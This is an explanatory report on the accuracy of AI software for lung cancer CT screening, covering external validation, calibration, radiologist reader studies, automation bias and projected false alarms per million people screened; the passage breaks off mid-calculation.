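The choice of patients is a better explanation for the low AUC than differences in the images. Everyone had a persistent nodule, and the researchers left out nodules that looked clearly benign or highly suspicious. This removed most of the easy comparisons that raise the AUC in screening. The images also differed, because 167 of the patients had scans with contrast dye, which Sybil's training scans did not include. But the AUC was still only 0.678 for the 121 patients who had ordinary CT scans without dye.

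The vision-language model that links scans to radiologists' descriptions had a similar drop in AUC, from 0.90 on 188 NLST patients to 0.77 on LUNGx, a public set of 70 patients with diagnostic scans, some taken with contrast dye. The difference of 0.13 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

The change looks worse at a threshold a clinic might use. To catch about 90% of the cancers, the model had to flag 34% of the cancer-free patients in the NLST set and 74% of those in LUNGx. Sybil, which had an AUC of 0.66 in LUNGx, had to flag 91% of the cancer-free patients there, which would make it almost useless for sorting LUNGx patients.

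Six radiologists who read the LUNGx scans earlier had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85, so the cases are hard for people too. The vision-language model did better than two of the six. Its AUC was 0.86 on the Duke screening data, which resemble the NLST more closely. Part of the drop on LUNGx therefore comes from harder cases, and an AUC alone can't show how much comes from the different scans.

### Routine scans with 5 mm slices

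Detection software has also had trouble with routine scans. In the earlier comparison on 5 mm slices, from a Japanese university hospital, two radiologists outperformed two commercial products. For that study, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) chose 102 patients with confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancer that had spread to the lungs from elsewhere. The patients' scans showed 353 nodules or larger masses.

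| Reader | Nodules and masses found | False marks per scan | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Fujifilm software | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plusman software | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

The Fujifilm software found only about four fewer nodules than Radiologist A, but it made about 540 false marks across the 102 scans, compared with the radiologist's 164. Many of the software's false marks were on forks in blood vessels or on the joints between the ribs and the breastbone.

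The software and the radiologists also made different types of error. Both products missed a large, conspicuous lung mass that both radiologists found, perhaps because their developers had trained them mostly on small nodules. Both also missed a cancer in the wall of a cyst. In another patient, they found a faint, hazy nodule that both radiologists had missed. Software that makes different errors from a radiologist can still help the radiologist, even if it is less accurate overall.

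The Plusman result is somewhat unfair to the product, which marks nodules from 2 mm. The reference standard included only solid nodules of at least 3 mm and hazy ones of at least 5 mm, so some of the marks counted as false were real nodules. Six patients accounted for 138 of the 353 nodules, so a different six could have changed the results noticeably.

Watanabe and colleagues think that thick slices probably contributed to the software's errors, and they cite an earlier study in which the Fujifilm product did well on thin-slice screening scans. But Watanabe's patients were also much sicker than people in screening, and half had a history of another cancer. Without thin slices from the same patients, nobody can separate the effect of slice thickness from that of the patients' health.

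### Experiments that change only the images

Researchers can isolate the effect of the images by comparing original and altered scans of the same patients. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) removed the slices above and below the lungs from NLST scans. They then ran Sybil on the original and trimmed scans of 153 patients, 36 of whom had cancer.

Trimming reduced Sybil's AUC from 0.886 to 0.837. At the threshold used, Sybil caught 20 of the 36 cancers instead of 26, and raised 11 false alarms instead of 16. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (lower is better), rose from 0.092 to 0.145. Assigning every patient the same 23.5% risk would have given a score of 0.18.

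The same trimming improved a general-purpose radiology model, RAD-DINO, whose AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.683, so a hospital can't assume that trimming affects every model the same way. Hoq and colleagues suspect that Sybil relies partly on image features outside the lungs. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Sybil was trained on untrimmed scans and does best on scans like those. Its training data also included NLST scans, possibly some of these 153 patients' originals, which would exaggerate the drop.

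In *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification Using Radiomics*, Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurements of nodules from LIDC-IDRI scans taken at a standard radiation dose, then tested them on real low-dose scans from the same collection. The AUC was 0.789 and sensitivity was 57%, meaning about 20 of 35 malignant nodules were correctly classified.

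They then used a neural network to make the training scans look like low-dose ones and retrained the classifiers. The best one had an AUC of 0.861 and caught about 26 of the 35. Training on the lower-quality images improved the classifier because they resembled the test images more closely.

The gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. First, these LIDC-IDRI labels are radiologists' opinions, not diagnoses. Second, the network that altered the training scans learned what low-dose images look like from the scans of all 315 low-dose patients, including those in the test. It did not use their labels, but a hospital could not train on scans from its future patients.

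### When the ranking is right but the risks are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% should have cancer. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would keep the same AUC, but the clinic would call back too many people.

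A lower cancer rate has much the same effect. Suppose a model learned from a group in which 4% had cancer, and a clinic uses it where only 0.5% do, as in the Korean health-check group that Lee and colleagues studied. If the cancers and the harmless nodules each look the same in both places, the odds need the same kind of correction as for a training set with extra cancers. For a predicted risk of 10%, the corrected odds are

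(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.005 ÷ 0.995) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.96) = 0.0134

and the corrected risk is 0.0134 ÷ 1.0134, or about 1.3%.

The correction depends heavily on the local cancer rate, which may be hard to know. In Kim's Korean group, 1.2% of people developed lung cancer within six years, more than twice the rate in the other group, although both groups were people of similar age having check-ups.

| Predicted risk, learned where 4% have cancer | Corrected risk where 1.2% do | Corrected risk where 0.5% do |
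|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 10.8% |

A clinic that orders an early repeat scan when the predicted risk is 6% or higher would call back everyone with a predicted risk of 10%, even if their real risk was only 1% to 3%. Where 0.5% of people have cancer, the clinic would need to raise its threshold to an uncorrected score of about 35%, which corresponds to a real risk of 6%.

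This correction moves every risk in the same direction, so it can't fix predictions like Sybil's at MD Anderson, which were too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. Fixing both errors requires outcomes from enough local patients to re-estimate the whole relationship between score and risk. PanCan's predictions there were mostly too low. Of the 183 patients with a predicted risk below 10%, 24 (13%) had lung cancer.

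Calibration can also differ between groups of people. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong) used data from 641,830 Americans who had smoked to test 16 formulas that estimate lung cancer risk before any scan. How well the formulas ranked people by risk generally differed little between racial and ethnic groups. But all 16 underestimated risk for Black participants, and 11 predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred.

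Those formulas rely on smoking history, and Black Americans have higher lung cancer rates than white Americans despite smoking less on average. Sybil uses only the scan, so it may not make the same error. But the AUCs reported from Chicago don't show whether it does, because they would be just as high if Sybil underestimated every Black participant's risk by a third.

### How often researchers check

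Two reviews from 2026 suggest that most developers do not test their models this thoroughly. Das searched five databases in August 2026 for studies of lung cancer AI on CT scans published since 2016, and found 9,843 separate records. An automated filter selected the 400 whose titles and abstracts most clearly fitted the topic, and reviewers read these in full and kept 278. Only 28.4% of the 278 studies had external validation, and only 20.1% assessed calibration. Only seven tried to predict future cancer, as Sybil does.

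The filter was designed more to avoid irrelevant papers than to find every relevant one, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Das also excluded preprints and conference abstracts. Including them would probably have lowered the percentages, since short reports have less room for such checks.

The other review, covered in AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026), counted new risk models of all kinds, including simple formulas. The researchers searched two databases for models published between January 2020 and January 2026. *Risk prediction for lung cancer screening*, an earlier version of the review, names the databases as Embase and MEDLINE. Of 2,462 records, 91 met the researchers' criteria. An earlier review had found 75 models from the previous 35 years.

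Fewer than half of the 91 models had undergone robust external validation, and even fewer had had their calibration checked on outside data. Of the 35 models that estimate whether a nodule is cancer, five had undergone this check. Doctors use such models to decide who needs a biopsy, so a wrong risk estimate can delay a diagnosis or lead to an unnecessary procedure.

These counts may slightly understate external testing, because the review looked for studies that proposed a new model, and other teams often publish external tests later, as they did for Sybil. But few models attract that much attention, especially those meant for people poorly represented in the NLST data. *Prediction models for early detection and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a 2026 review of 31 models for people who have never smoked, found that researchers had tested only six on independent data. One team had tested its model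 on the same data it had used to build it.

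## What changes when radiologists read with the software in an experiment?

In most clinics, a radiologist decides what to do with the software's output. She may ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong one, so the software's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many patients get the right answer.

Radiologists using the software can still be much less accurate than the software alone. In *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 12 Chinese radiologists with one to five years' experience judged whether 463 nodules were benign or malignant. All 400 patients had undergone surgery, which gave a tissue diagnosis for every nodule. The software alone had an AUC of 0.954. The radiologists averaged 0.667 without it and 0.776 with it.

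The study's error rates show why the radiologists gained so little of the software's advantage:

| Per 100 nodules of each kind | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists wrong without the software | 40 | 31 |
| Wrong answers that they corrected with it | 17 | 13 |
| Right answers that became wrong with it | 4 | 5 |
| Radiologists wrong with the software | 27 | 23 |
| Software wrong on its own | 15 | 5 |

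The radiologists corrected fewer than half of their mistakes and made some new ones. Some of these changes would have happened without the software, because a radiologist who reads the same scan twice sometimes changes her mind. The radiologists would have made far fewer errors if they had copied the software. But nobody had told them how accurate it was, and its only output was "benign" or "malignant", so they had little reason to trust it over their own judgement.

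### Reading every scan twice

Zhu and colleagues used the standard design for such experiments, the multireader, multicase study. Every radiologist reads every scan twice, once with the software and once without. Researchers then compare each radiologist's two sets of answers, so a difference can't come from one group of radiologists being better or having easier scans.

A radiologist who remembered a scan from the first reading would spoil the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a gap of at least four weeks between readings.

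The order of the readings also matters. If everyone read without the software first, an improvement the second time might come from practice. In a crossover design, each radiologist reads half of the scans with the software and half without it in the first session, and swaps the halves in the second, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

Another method needs only one session. The radiologist records an opinion, sees the software's marks, and can then revise the opinion. This suits software meant as a second check, but it gives the radiologist extra time on every scan, which might by itself improve the answers. The FDA also warns that radiologists who know they will see the software's marks may report less on their first look, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

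Both methods need a good reference standard. The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* found three studies in which radiologists identified more actionable nodules with software, but none had a reference standard, so it is unknown whether the extra nodules were cancer.

### Why the number of radiologists matters

Twelve radiologists judging 463 nodules make 5,556 pairs of readings, but the pairs are not independent evidence. The software helps some radiologists more than others. In Zhu's trial, one radiologist's error rate fell from 34% to 12%, while another's stayed at 27% because new errors cancelled out the corrections. A different twelve might have gained more or less on average. The choice of patients matters too, since a set of unusually misleading nodules lowers everyone's score.

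A common analysis, the Obuchowski–Rockette model, allows for both kinds of variation. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write it as

AUC(i, j) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + τR(i, j) + ε(i, j)

for radiologist j in condition i, which is either with or without the software. Here μ is the overall average, τ is the effect of the condition, and R is the radiologist's general skill. The term τR is the amount by which the software's effect on this radiologist differs from its average effect. The last term, ε, is the error that comes from testing only a sample of patients. The model allows these errors to be correlated, because all the radiologists read the same scans.

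An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that six radiologists gain 0.03 in AUC on average, and that the choice of patients gives this gain a standard error of 0.010. The gain is three standard errors above zero and looks convincing. But if the true gain varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error is really

√(0.010² + 0.04² ÷ 6) = 0.019

and a gain of about 1.6 standard errors could easily be chance. Using four times as many patients would reduce the standard error only to 0.017, while using four times as many radiologists would reduce it to 0.013.

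Hillis and Schartz calculate a similar trade-off from a study in which radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study would need 170 patients with six radiologists, or 213 with five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

Researchers can also leave out the variation between radiologists. They then need fewer patients, but their conclusions apply only to the radiologists who took part.

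### Google's study in the United States and Japan

Google tested a newer version of its 2019 model as an aid to radiologists. Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, used 627 low-dose scans, 141 of them from people with cancer. Six US radiologists read 330 of the scans twice, and six Japanese radiologists read the other 297 twice, for a total of 7,524 readings. Two of the US radiologists dropped out midway and two others replaced them. The US radiologists averaged 17 years' experience and the Japanese radiologists 23.

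The software gave each scan one of four ratings, from no suspicion to highly suspicious, and circled up to three regions. *Computer-aided diagnosis for lung cancer screening* (Kiraly and Pilgrim, 2024) explains that Google chose these general ratings so that radiologists could combine them with the guidelines they normally used. The radiologists gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100, a category from their own country's scoring system, and a recommended next step.

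| Measure | US, without | US, with | Japan, without | Japan, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity, national scoring system | 67.3% | 67.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Specificity, national scoring system | 57% | 63% | 23% | 30% |
| Specificity, any follow-up recommended | 57% | 63% | 61% | 66% |

Before rounding, the AUC rose by 0.023 in both countries. The US result was statistically significant (P = 0.02), but the researchers tested only for an improvement because they considered no other effect meaningful. Software can also make radiologists worse, so a two-sided test would have been fairer. It would roughly double the P-value to 0.04. In Japan, where only 17 patients had cancer, P was 0.18 and the gain could easily be due to chance.

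The evidence for better specificity is stronger. Under the national scoring systems, specificity rose by 5.5 percentage points in the US and 6.7 in Japan, with no loss of sensitivity. US radiologists wrongly flagged an average of about 11 fewer of the 206 cancer-free patients, and Japanese radiologists about 19 fewer of 280. Both increases had P < 0.001, but these P-values come from reshuffling the results patient by patient while keeping the same radiologists. This is good evidence that these radiologists would also do better on other scans like these, but weaker evidence that other radiologists would.

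### Why the two countries started so far apart

The US radiologists' unaided AUC was much lower mainly because their scans were harder. The researchers had chosen many of the cancer-free US patients because they had undergone a biopsy or had large nodules, while the Japanese set included every cancer-free patient available. The software's AUC was also lower on the US scans, at 0.75 compared with 0.88 on the Japanese scans. Its 2019 predecessor had reached 0.944 on ordinary NLST cases.

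Harder scans may not explain the whole difference. The software's AUC differed by 0.13 between the two countries, and the radiologists' by 0.23. Google had trained the software only on North American scans, and the Japanese set included more part-solid nodules and scans from scanners the software had not been trained on. The software may therefore have done worse in Japan than it would have on equally easy US scans. With 17 cancers, chance could also explain much of the discrepancy.

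Specificity under the national scoring systems differed in the opposite direction because the two systems set different thresholds. In the US figure, a scan is positive at Lung-RADS category 3 or higher. In the Japanese figure, it is positive at category B or higher on the Sendai scale, which is a much lower threshold. At that threshold, the Japanese radiologists reached 98% sensitivity but flagged 77% of the people without cancer. Unaided specificity was similar in the two countries, at 57% and 61%, when any recommendation of follow-up counted as positive.

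Case mix also affects how much the software appears to help. When Kiraly and colleagues reweighted the NLST part of the US set to resemble the whole trial, unaided specificity rose to 83%, and the gain in specificity from the software shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 3.4. Kiraly and Pilgrim estimate that the software might spare one in every 15 to 20 people screened an unnecessary follow-up, which matches the gains on the original test sets. A gain of 3.4 points would spare about one in 29 people without cancer.

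The Japanese radiologists improved even though the software ranked patients less accurately than they did. It put 8 of the 17 cancers in its highest category, along with only about 1% of the cancer-free patients, which was slightly better than the radiologists' own highest category. Its strongest warnings could therefore be useful even if its other ratings were not. The radiologists also seem to have had some idea of when to ignore the software, since they called it at least somewhat useful in 97% of cases for the cancers on which it did well, but in only 38% for those on which it did badly.

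### A larger gain from finding small cancers

*Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection* (Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues, January 2026) reported a much larger benefit. Sixteen US radiologists read 340 scans with and without the software, with a month between the two readings. Of these, 133 showed lung cancer, 61 showed only benign nodules and 146 were normal.

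When radiologists used the software, the AUC for cancer rose from 0.65 to 0.76 and sensitivity rose from 0.59 to 0.73, while specificity stayed between 0.91 and 0.92. The average reading time fell by 12.9%, from 133 to 116 seconds. Yee, in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, quotes the researchers as saying that sensitivity increased by 24.3%. This relative increase equals 14 percentage points.

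Here are the main differences between the experiments:

| Study | Patients or scans with cancer | Radiologists | Software displayed | AUC without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiraly, US | 38% | 6, averaging 17 years' experience | Suspicion rating, up to three circled regions | 0.70, 0.72 |
| Kiraly, Japan | 6% | 6, averaging 23 years | Suspicion rating, up to three circled regions | 0.93, 0.96 |
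| Schroeder | 39% | 16, with varied experience | Thumbnails of suspected nodules, suspicion level | 0.65, 0.76 |
| Zhu | 51% | 12, with 1 to 5 years | Benign or malignant | 0.67, 0.78 |

Schroeder's AUC comes from a localization analysis, in which a cancer counts only if the radiologist marks the right place. A missed cancer scores nothing, whereas in an ordinary AUC it would score half a point against every cancer-free scan with the same rating. Finding a missed cancer can therefore raise the localization AUC by up to twice as much as it would an ordinary AUC. This makes Schroeder's gain of 0.109 look larger beside Google's 0.023, but it can't account for a nearly fivefold difference.

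The choice of cases probably explains more. Google's US set included many suspicious but benign nodules, and the software helped radiologists dismiss them. Schroeder's radiologists had to find small cancers in a set with many normal scans, and the software pointed out cancers they might have overlooked. Of the 91 scans with small cancers, 64 came from early rounds of the NLST, and the trial's radiologists had missed some of these cancers. Software has more room to help with such cases because radiologists are known to overlook them. According to Yee, the gains were largest on screening scans, particularly for small nodules and cancers under 10 mm.

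The displays also suited different tasks. According to *AI support enhances lung nodule detection*, Schroeder's software first showed a thumbnail image of each suspected nodule. A radiologist could go straight to each location instead of searching hundreds of slices, which may also be why reading was faster. Google's software circled at most three regions, and none if it classified the scan as negative. It still saved the Japanese radiologists 14 seconds per scan, or 8%.

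Experience may still matter, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the Google and Schroeder results, because Schroeder's radiologists benefited at every level of experience. *AI-Assistance Improving Lung Nodule Risk Assessment in Lung Cancer Screening*, presented by Voyton, Siot and colleagues at a European congress, reported a test of Median Technologies' software with 16 US radiologists and 480 screening patients. The radiologists' average AUC rose only from 0.828 to 0.843 with the software. Those with two to six years' experience gained the most, at 4.8%. Median funded the study.

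### When the software is wrong

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes two opposite ways radiologists can misuse software. They can rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is right (algorithmic aversion).

An ordinary reader study is a poor test of automation bias, because good software makes too few mistakes to show how radiologists respond to them. Researchers can instead give wrong advice on purpose. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,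 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A 2026 mammography experiment found a similar effect on missed cancers. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. But the test set was small and unusual. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the software gave false-negative results on 14 of the 60 mammograms and false-positive results on 14. Radiologists might react differently to software that was seldom wrong.

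If the same drop of 32 points occurred with lung CT, software that missed 20% of cancers would cost

0.20 × 32 = 6.4 percentage points

of sensitivity. It would then have to raise sensitivity by 8 points on the other 80% of cancers just to break even. Schroeder's software missed about 20% of nodules, yet the radiologists gained 14 points overall, so any over-reliance did not outweigh the benefit. But an average gain can still hide a loss on the cancers that the software missed.

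Direct evidence from lung CT is limited. Zhu and colleagues found that radiologists using the software were right more often when it was right than when it was wrong, even after adjusting for the nodule's difficulty and the radiologist's qualifications. This would happen if radiologists followed the software's errors as well as its correct answers. It could also happen without over-reliance, if some nodules misled both the software and the radiologists in ways the measure of difficulty didn't capture.

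Radiologists also rejected correct advice. In Schroeder's study, they dismissed some cancers that the software had flagged, particularly ones with unusual shapes. In Zhu's trial, they often kept a wrong answer when a benign nodule looked malignant or a malignant one looked benign. In an older chest X-ray study, *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, and 25 of the 32 were on nodules that were hard to see. Radiologists may therefore be most likely to reject correct advice on difficult nodules, where they most need it.

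### Do attitudes make a difference?

Santos, Santos and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, asked 12 radiologists about their attitudes after they had read 240 lung CT cases with and without software. On a five-point scale, the radiologists' median trust was 4 for the software's detection of nodules and 3 for its estimates of cancer risk. The difference seems sensible, because a radiologist can check a marked nodule more easily than a risk estimate.

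Five of the 12 said they would consider a suggestion even if it contradicted their first impression. Their accuracy improved by 6.25%, compared with 3.02% for the other seven. The reported P value for the difference is 0.028, but the 95% confidence interval for the group of five runs from −1.95% to 8.35% and contains the other group's entire interval. The difference is therefore weak evidence that readers' attitudes affect how much they improve.

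Zhu and colleagues found no link between the benefit of the software and the radiologists' attitudes, experience or personality. They blame deceptive nodules instead. But they had only 12 radiologists, all near the start of their careers, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of attitude or experience. A hospital can't conclude from either study that choosing radiologists who trust software, or training them to trust it, would help its patients.

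### What the test conditions leave out

Researchers enrich test sets with cancers because a typical set of a few hundred screening scans would contain only a few. As a result, more of the software's marks are correct than would be in screening. Schroeder's software made 1.37 false marks per scan. If it marked 80% of the cancers, the radiologists saw about four false marks for every cancer it marked. In screening, where about 1 scan in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, they would see about 170. Radiologists might gradually stop taking the marks seriously, and an experiment with an enriched set wouldn't show this.

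Google told its radiologists that it had added cancer cases, but not how many, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Extra alertness affects readings both with and without the software, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the software's benefit. It could hide some of that benefit if software helps most when a radiologist is tired and expects every scan to be normal.

Radiologists might check the software's output more carefully in a clinic, where their answers affect patients, than in an experiment. Researchers in a Seoul trial suggested such checking as one reason software saved no time there, AuntMinnie reports.

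As in LUNA25, the radiologists lacked some of their usual information. Google gave its radiologists earlier scans for some patients, but no smoking histories. Zhu's radiologists had no clinical information. They did have a handbook showing where every nodule was, so the trial did not test whether they could find nodules. It also did not include a senior radiologist, who in China would normally review a junior colleague's reading. A senior radiologist might already catch many of the mistakes that the software helped to correct, in which case patients would benefit less than the trial suggests.

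## What would these accuracy figures mean for a million people screened?

About half of the cases in some of the reader studies were cancers, whereas in a screening programme about one scan in a hundred, or fewer, leads to a cancer diagnosis. The same sensitivity and specificity would therefore produce a very different mix of right and wrong results in screening.

Two measures take the cancer rate into account. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who do not. If p is the proportion of people with cancer, then

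PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [(sensitivity × p) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

NPV = [specificity × (1 − p)] ÷ [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

Suppose that a million people come for screening, that 0.5% of them have lung cancer, and that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 4,500 of the 5,000 people with cancer. It also flags 99,500 of the 995,000 people without it, so

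PPV = 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 99,500) = 4.3%

Only about one flagged person in 23 has cancer. The test clears 895,500 healthy people and 500 with cancer, which gives an NPV of 99.94%. With the same test, the PPV rises steeply as cancer becomes more common:

| People with cancer | Cancers flagged per million | False alarms per million | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 99,500 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |
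| 4% | 36,000 | 96,000 | 27% |
| 39% | 351,000 | 61,000 | 85% |

The last row has the cancer rate of Schroeder's reader study.

Because so few people screened have cancer, specificity affects the PPV much more than sensitivity does. At 0.5% prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 4.3%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% increases the PPV to only 4.8%, while raising the specificity to 95% instead increases it to 8.3%.

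The 0.5% cancer rate is probably a little low for people who have smoked heavily. EMJ's *NHS Lung Cancer Screening Scales Imaging Nationwide* reports that England's programme has diagnosed 7,193 lung cancers from just over a million scans, or about 0.7%. In the NLST and NELSON trials, the rate was closer to 1%.

### The Warwick review

The best-known projection of this kind comes from *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review by University of Warwick researchers. They found 11 studies of commercial products that detect and measure nodules on screening scans, covering six products and 19,770 patients, and judged all 11 to be at high risk of bias. Several used test sets with extra nodules, and some compared readers using the software with different readers working without it.

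Seven of the studies compared trained radiologists with and without software. Sensitivity rose with software in all seven, and specificity usually fell. The reviewers estimated that, per million people screened, software would help find 150 to 750 more cancers, but 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer would have unnecessary follow-up.

It would be natural to read those ranges as a cautious case (150 cancers for 59,700 false alarms) and an ambitious one (750 for 79,600). No study found either combination. The Warwick supplement gives the figures for each study separately, and the smallest gain came with the largest cost:

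| Study | Sensitivity without and with | Specificity without and with | Extra cancers | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang, 2021 | 94%, 97% | 91%, 83% | 150 | 79,600 | 531 |
| Park, 2022 | 85%, 92% | 82%, 76% | 350 | 59,700 | 171 |
| Lo, 2018 | 65%, 80% | 90%, 84% | 750 | 59,700 | 80 |

For Hwang's study, the calculations are 5,000 × (0.97 − 0.94) = 150 and 995,000 × (0.91 − 0.83) = 79,600. If 1% of people had cancer instead of 0.5%, the extra cancers would double and the false alarms would hardly change, so each ratio of false alarms to extra cancers would roughly halve.

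The gain of 150 cancers is little better than a guess. Hwang and colleagues studied a Korean screening programme in which radiologists caught 15 of 16 cancers before the software was introduced and 30 of 31 after. If they had caught the one they missed before the software, it would appear to lose about 160 cancers per million people screened instead of gaining 150. The fall in specificity was measured in thousands of people and is far too large to be chance, though the two periods also involved different patients and partly different hospitals.

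Lo's figure of 750 is probably too high. The radiologists in that experiment got credit for marking a cancer, and apparently did not have to decide that it needed follow-up. In a clinic, a radiologist who notices a small cancer but only schedules another scan in a year has effectively missed it. Lo and colleagues also tested an early version of the product that was not yet on sale.

Most false alarms would mean an extra scan and some months of worry, but a few would lead to invasive procedures. At the rates seen in the NLST, 59,700 to 79,600 extra false alarms would lead to 1,600 to 2,100 invasive procedures, including 570 to 770 operations, and 42 to 56 major complications. The true numbers could well be lower, because doctors now follow stricter rules about which nodules to biopsy.

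Part of the extra work comes from software changing the categories radiologists choose. In one experiment in the review, radiologists put 53% of scans in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 without software and 66% with it. Their median reading time fell from 160 to 86 seconds with software, but each extra scan they ordered would take scanner time and need reading too.

### Has newer software fixed the false alarms?

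The products in the Warwick review find and measure nodules but do not estimate whether a nodule is cancer. They can help a radiologist notice a nodule they missed, but are less help in dismissing a harmless one. Google's assistant rates how suspicious the findings are, and it raised specificity in both countries where Kiraly and colleagues tested it. Even the 3.4-percentage-point gain they calculated for a more typical mix of patients would spare about 34,000 people per million a false alarm.

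Taken at face value, the 14-point rise in sensitivity in Schroeder's study would mean detecting 700 more cancers per million people screened, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain would probably be smaller with a mix of cancers that were easier to detect.

Other recent results look more like the Warwick ones. *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* reports that software working alone called 35% of 779 scans positive, compared with 19% for expert radiologists. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes a prospective trial in Seoul in which radiologists also spotted more suspicious nodules when they used software.

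Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled seven studies in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* and found that radiologists' sensitivity for nodules was 1.39 times as high with software as without it. Four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan reported more with software. Although the paper is recent, Singh and colleagues set no date limit and included programs that predate deep learning, so their result is weak evidence of how the best current products perform.

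### What is an extra cancer worth?

The value of finding an extra cancer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the radiologist had missed it, the next yearly scan might have caught it while it was still curable, or it might have spread in the meantime. It might also never have caused harm, in which case finding it is overdiagnosis and the patient has an unnecessary operation.

NELSON gives a rough idea of how many deaths are prevented, on average, per cancer found. Screening found 203 cancers in the men who had scans, and after ten years there were 50 fewer lung cancer deaths among them than in the similar-sized unscreened group, or about one death avoided for every four cancers found. If finding the extra cancers with software prevented deaths at the same rate, the gains in the three Warwick studies would prevent about 37 deaths per million people screened based on Hwang, 86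 based on Park and 185 based on Lo.

Lo's result looks clearly worthwhile when weighed against 42 to 56 major complications from the extra false alarms, but Hwang's doesn't. Even these estimates overstate the software's benefit, because NELSON compared screening with no screening, whereas a cancer that a radiologist misses in a yearly programme can still be found at the next year's scan.

Extra cancers may also be overdiagnosed more often than average. A fast-growing tumour is small and detectable only briefly before it causes symptoms, while a slow one can be visible on scans for years, so searching harder for small abnormalities will find a disproportionate number of slow tumours. The extent of overdiagnosis was uncertain even in NELSON, and nobody has measured it for cancers that only software detected.

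This matters most for subsolid nodules, which look partly or wholly hazy on a scan. Some are cancers that take years to grow, and doctors often prefer to watch them. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on low-dose scans of 990 Swedish women who had smoked heavily. Radiologists referred 63 of them for a diagnostic work-up, and 15 had lung cancer, a PPV of 24%. Another 14 had no diagnosis or treatment by the end of the study, mainly because their nodules were small and hazy.

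If all 14 of those nodules were slow-growing cancers and doctors had removed them, the PPV would have been 29 ÷ 63 = 46%. The programme would have looked almost twice as accurate, but it isn't clear that any of the women would have been better off.

The share of cancers found at stage I, the earliest stage, has the same weakness. In England's programme it is 63.1%, which is encouraging because early tumours are easier to cure. But suppose a clinic finds 100 cancers, 60 of them at stage I, and then buys software that finds 20 more, all harmless and at stage I. The share rises from 60% to 80 ÷ 120 = 67%, and the number of deaths stays the same.

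### Weighing a cancer found against false alarms

Decision-curve analysis puts cancers and false alarms on one scale. It starts from a threshold risk, t, at which a doctor would be equally content to call a patient back or not. Suppose that t is 1%. Among 100 people with that risk, one has cancer and 99 do not. A doctor who is undecided about calling them back is in effect treating one cancer found as worth 99 false alarms. In general,

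net benefit = [cancers flagged − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ people screened

A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the one they find reasonable. For the change that software makes in Lo's study, a threshold of 1% gives

750 − (59,700 ÷ 99) = 147

per million people screened. Software-assisted reading is then as good as finding 147 more cancers with no extra false alarms. The same calculation for all three studies gives:

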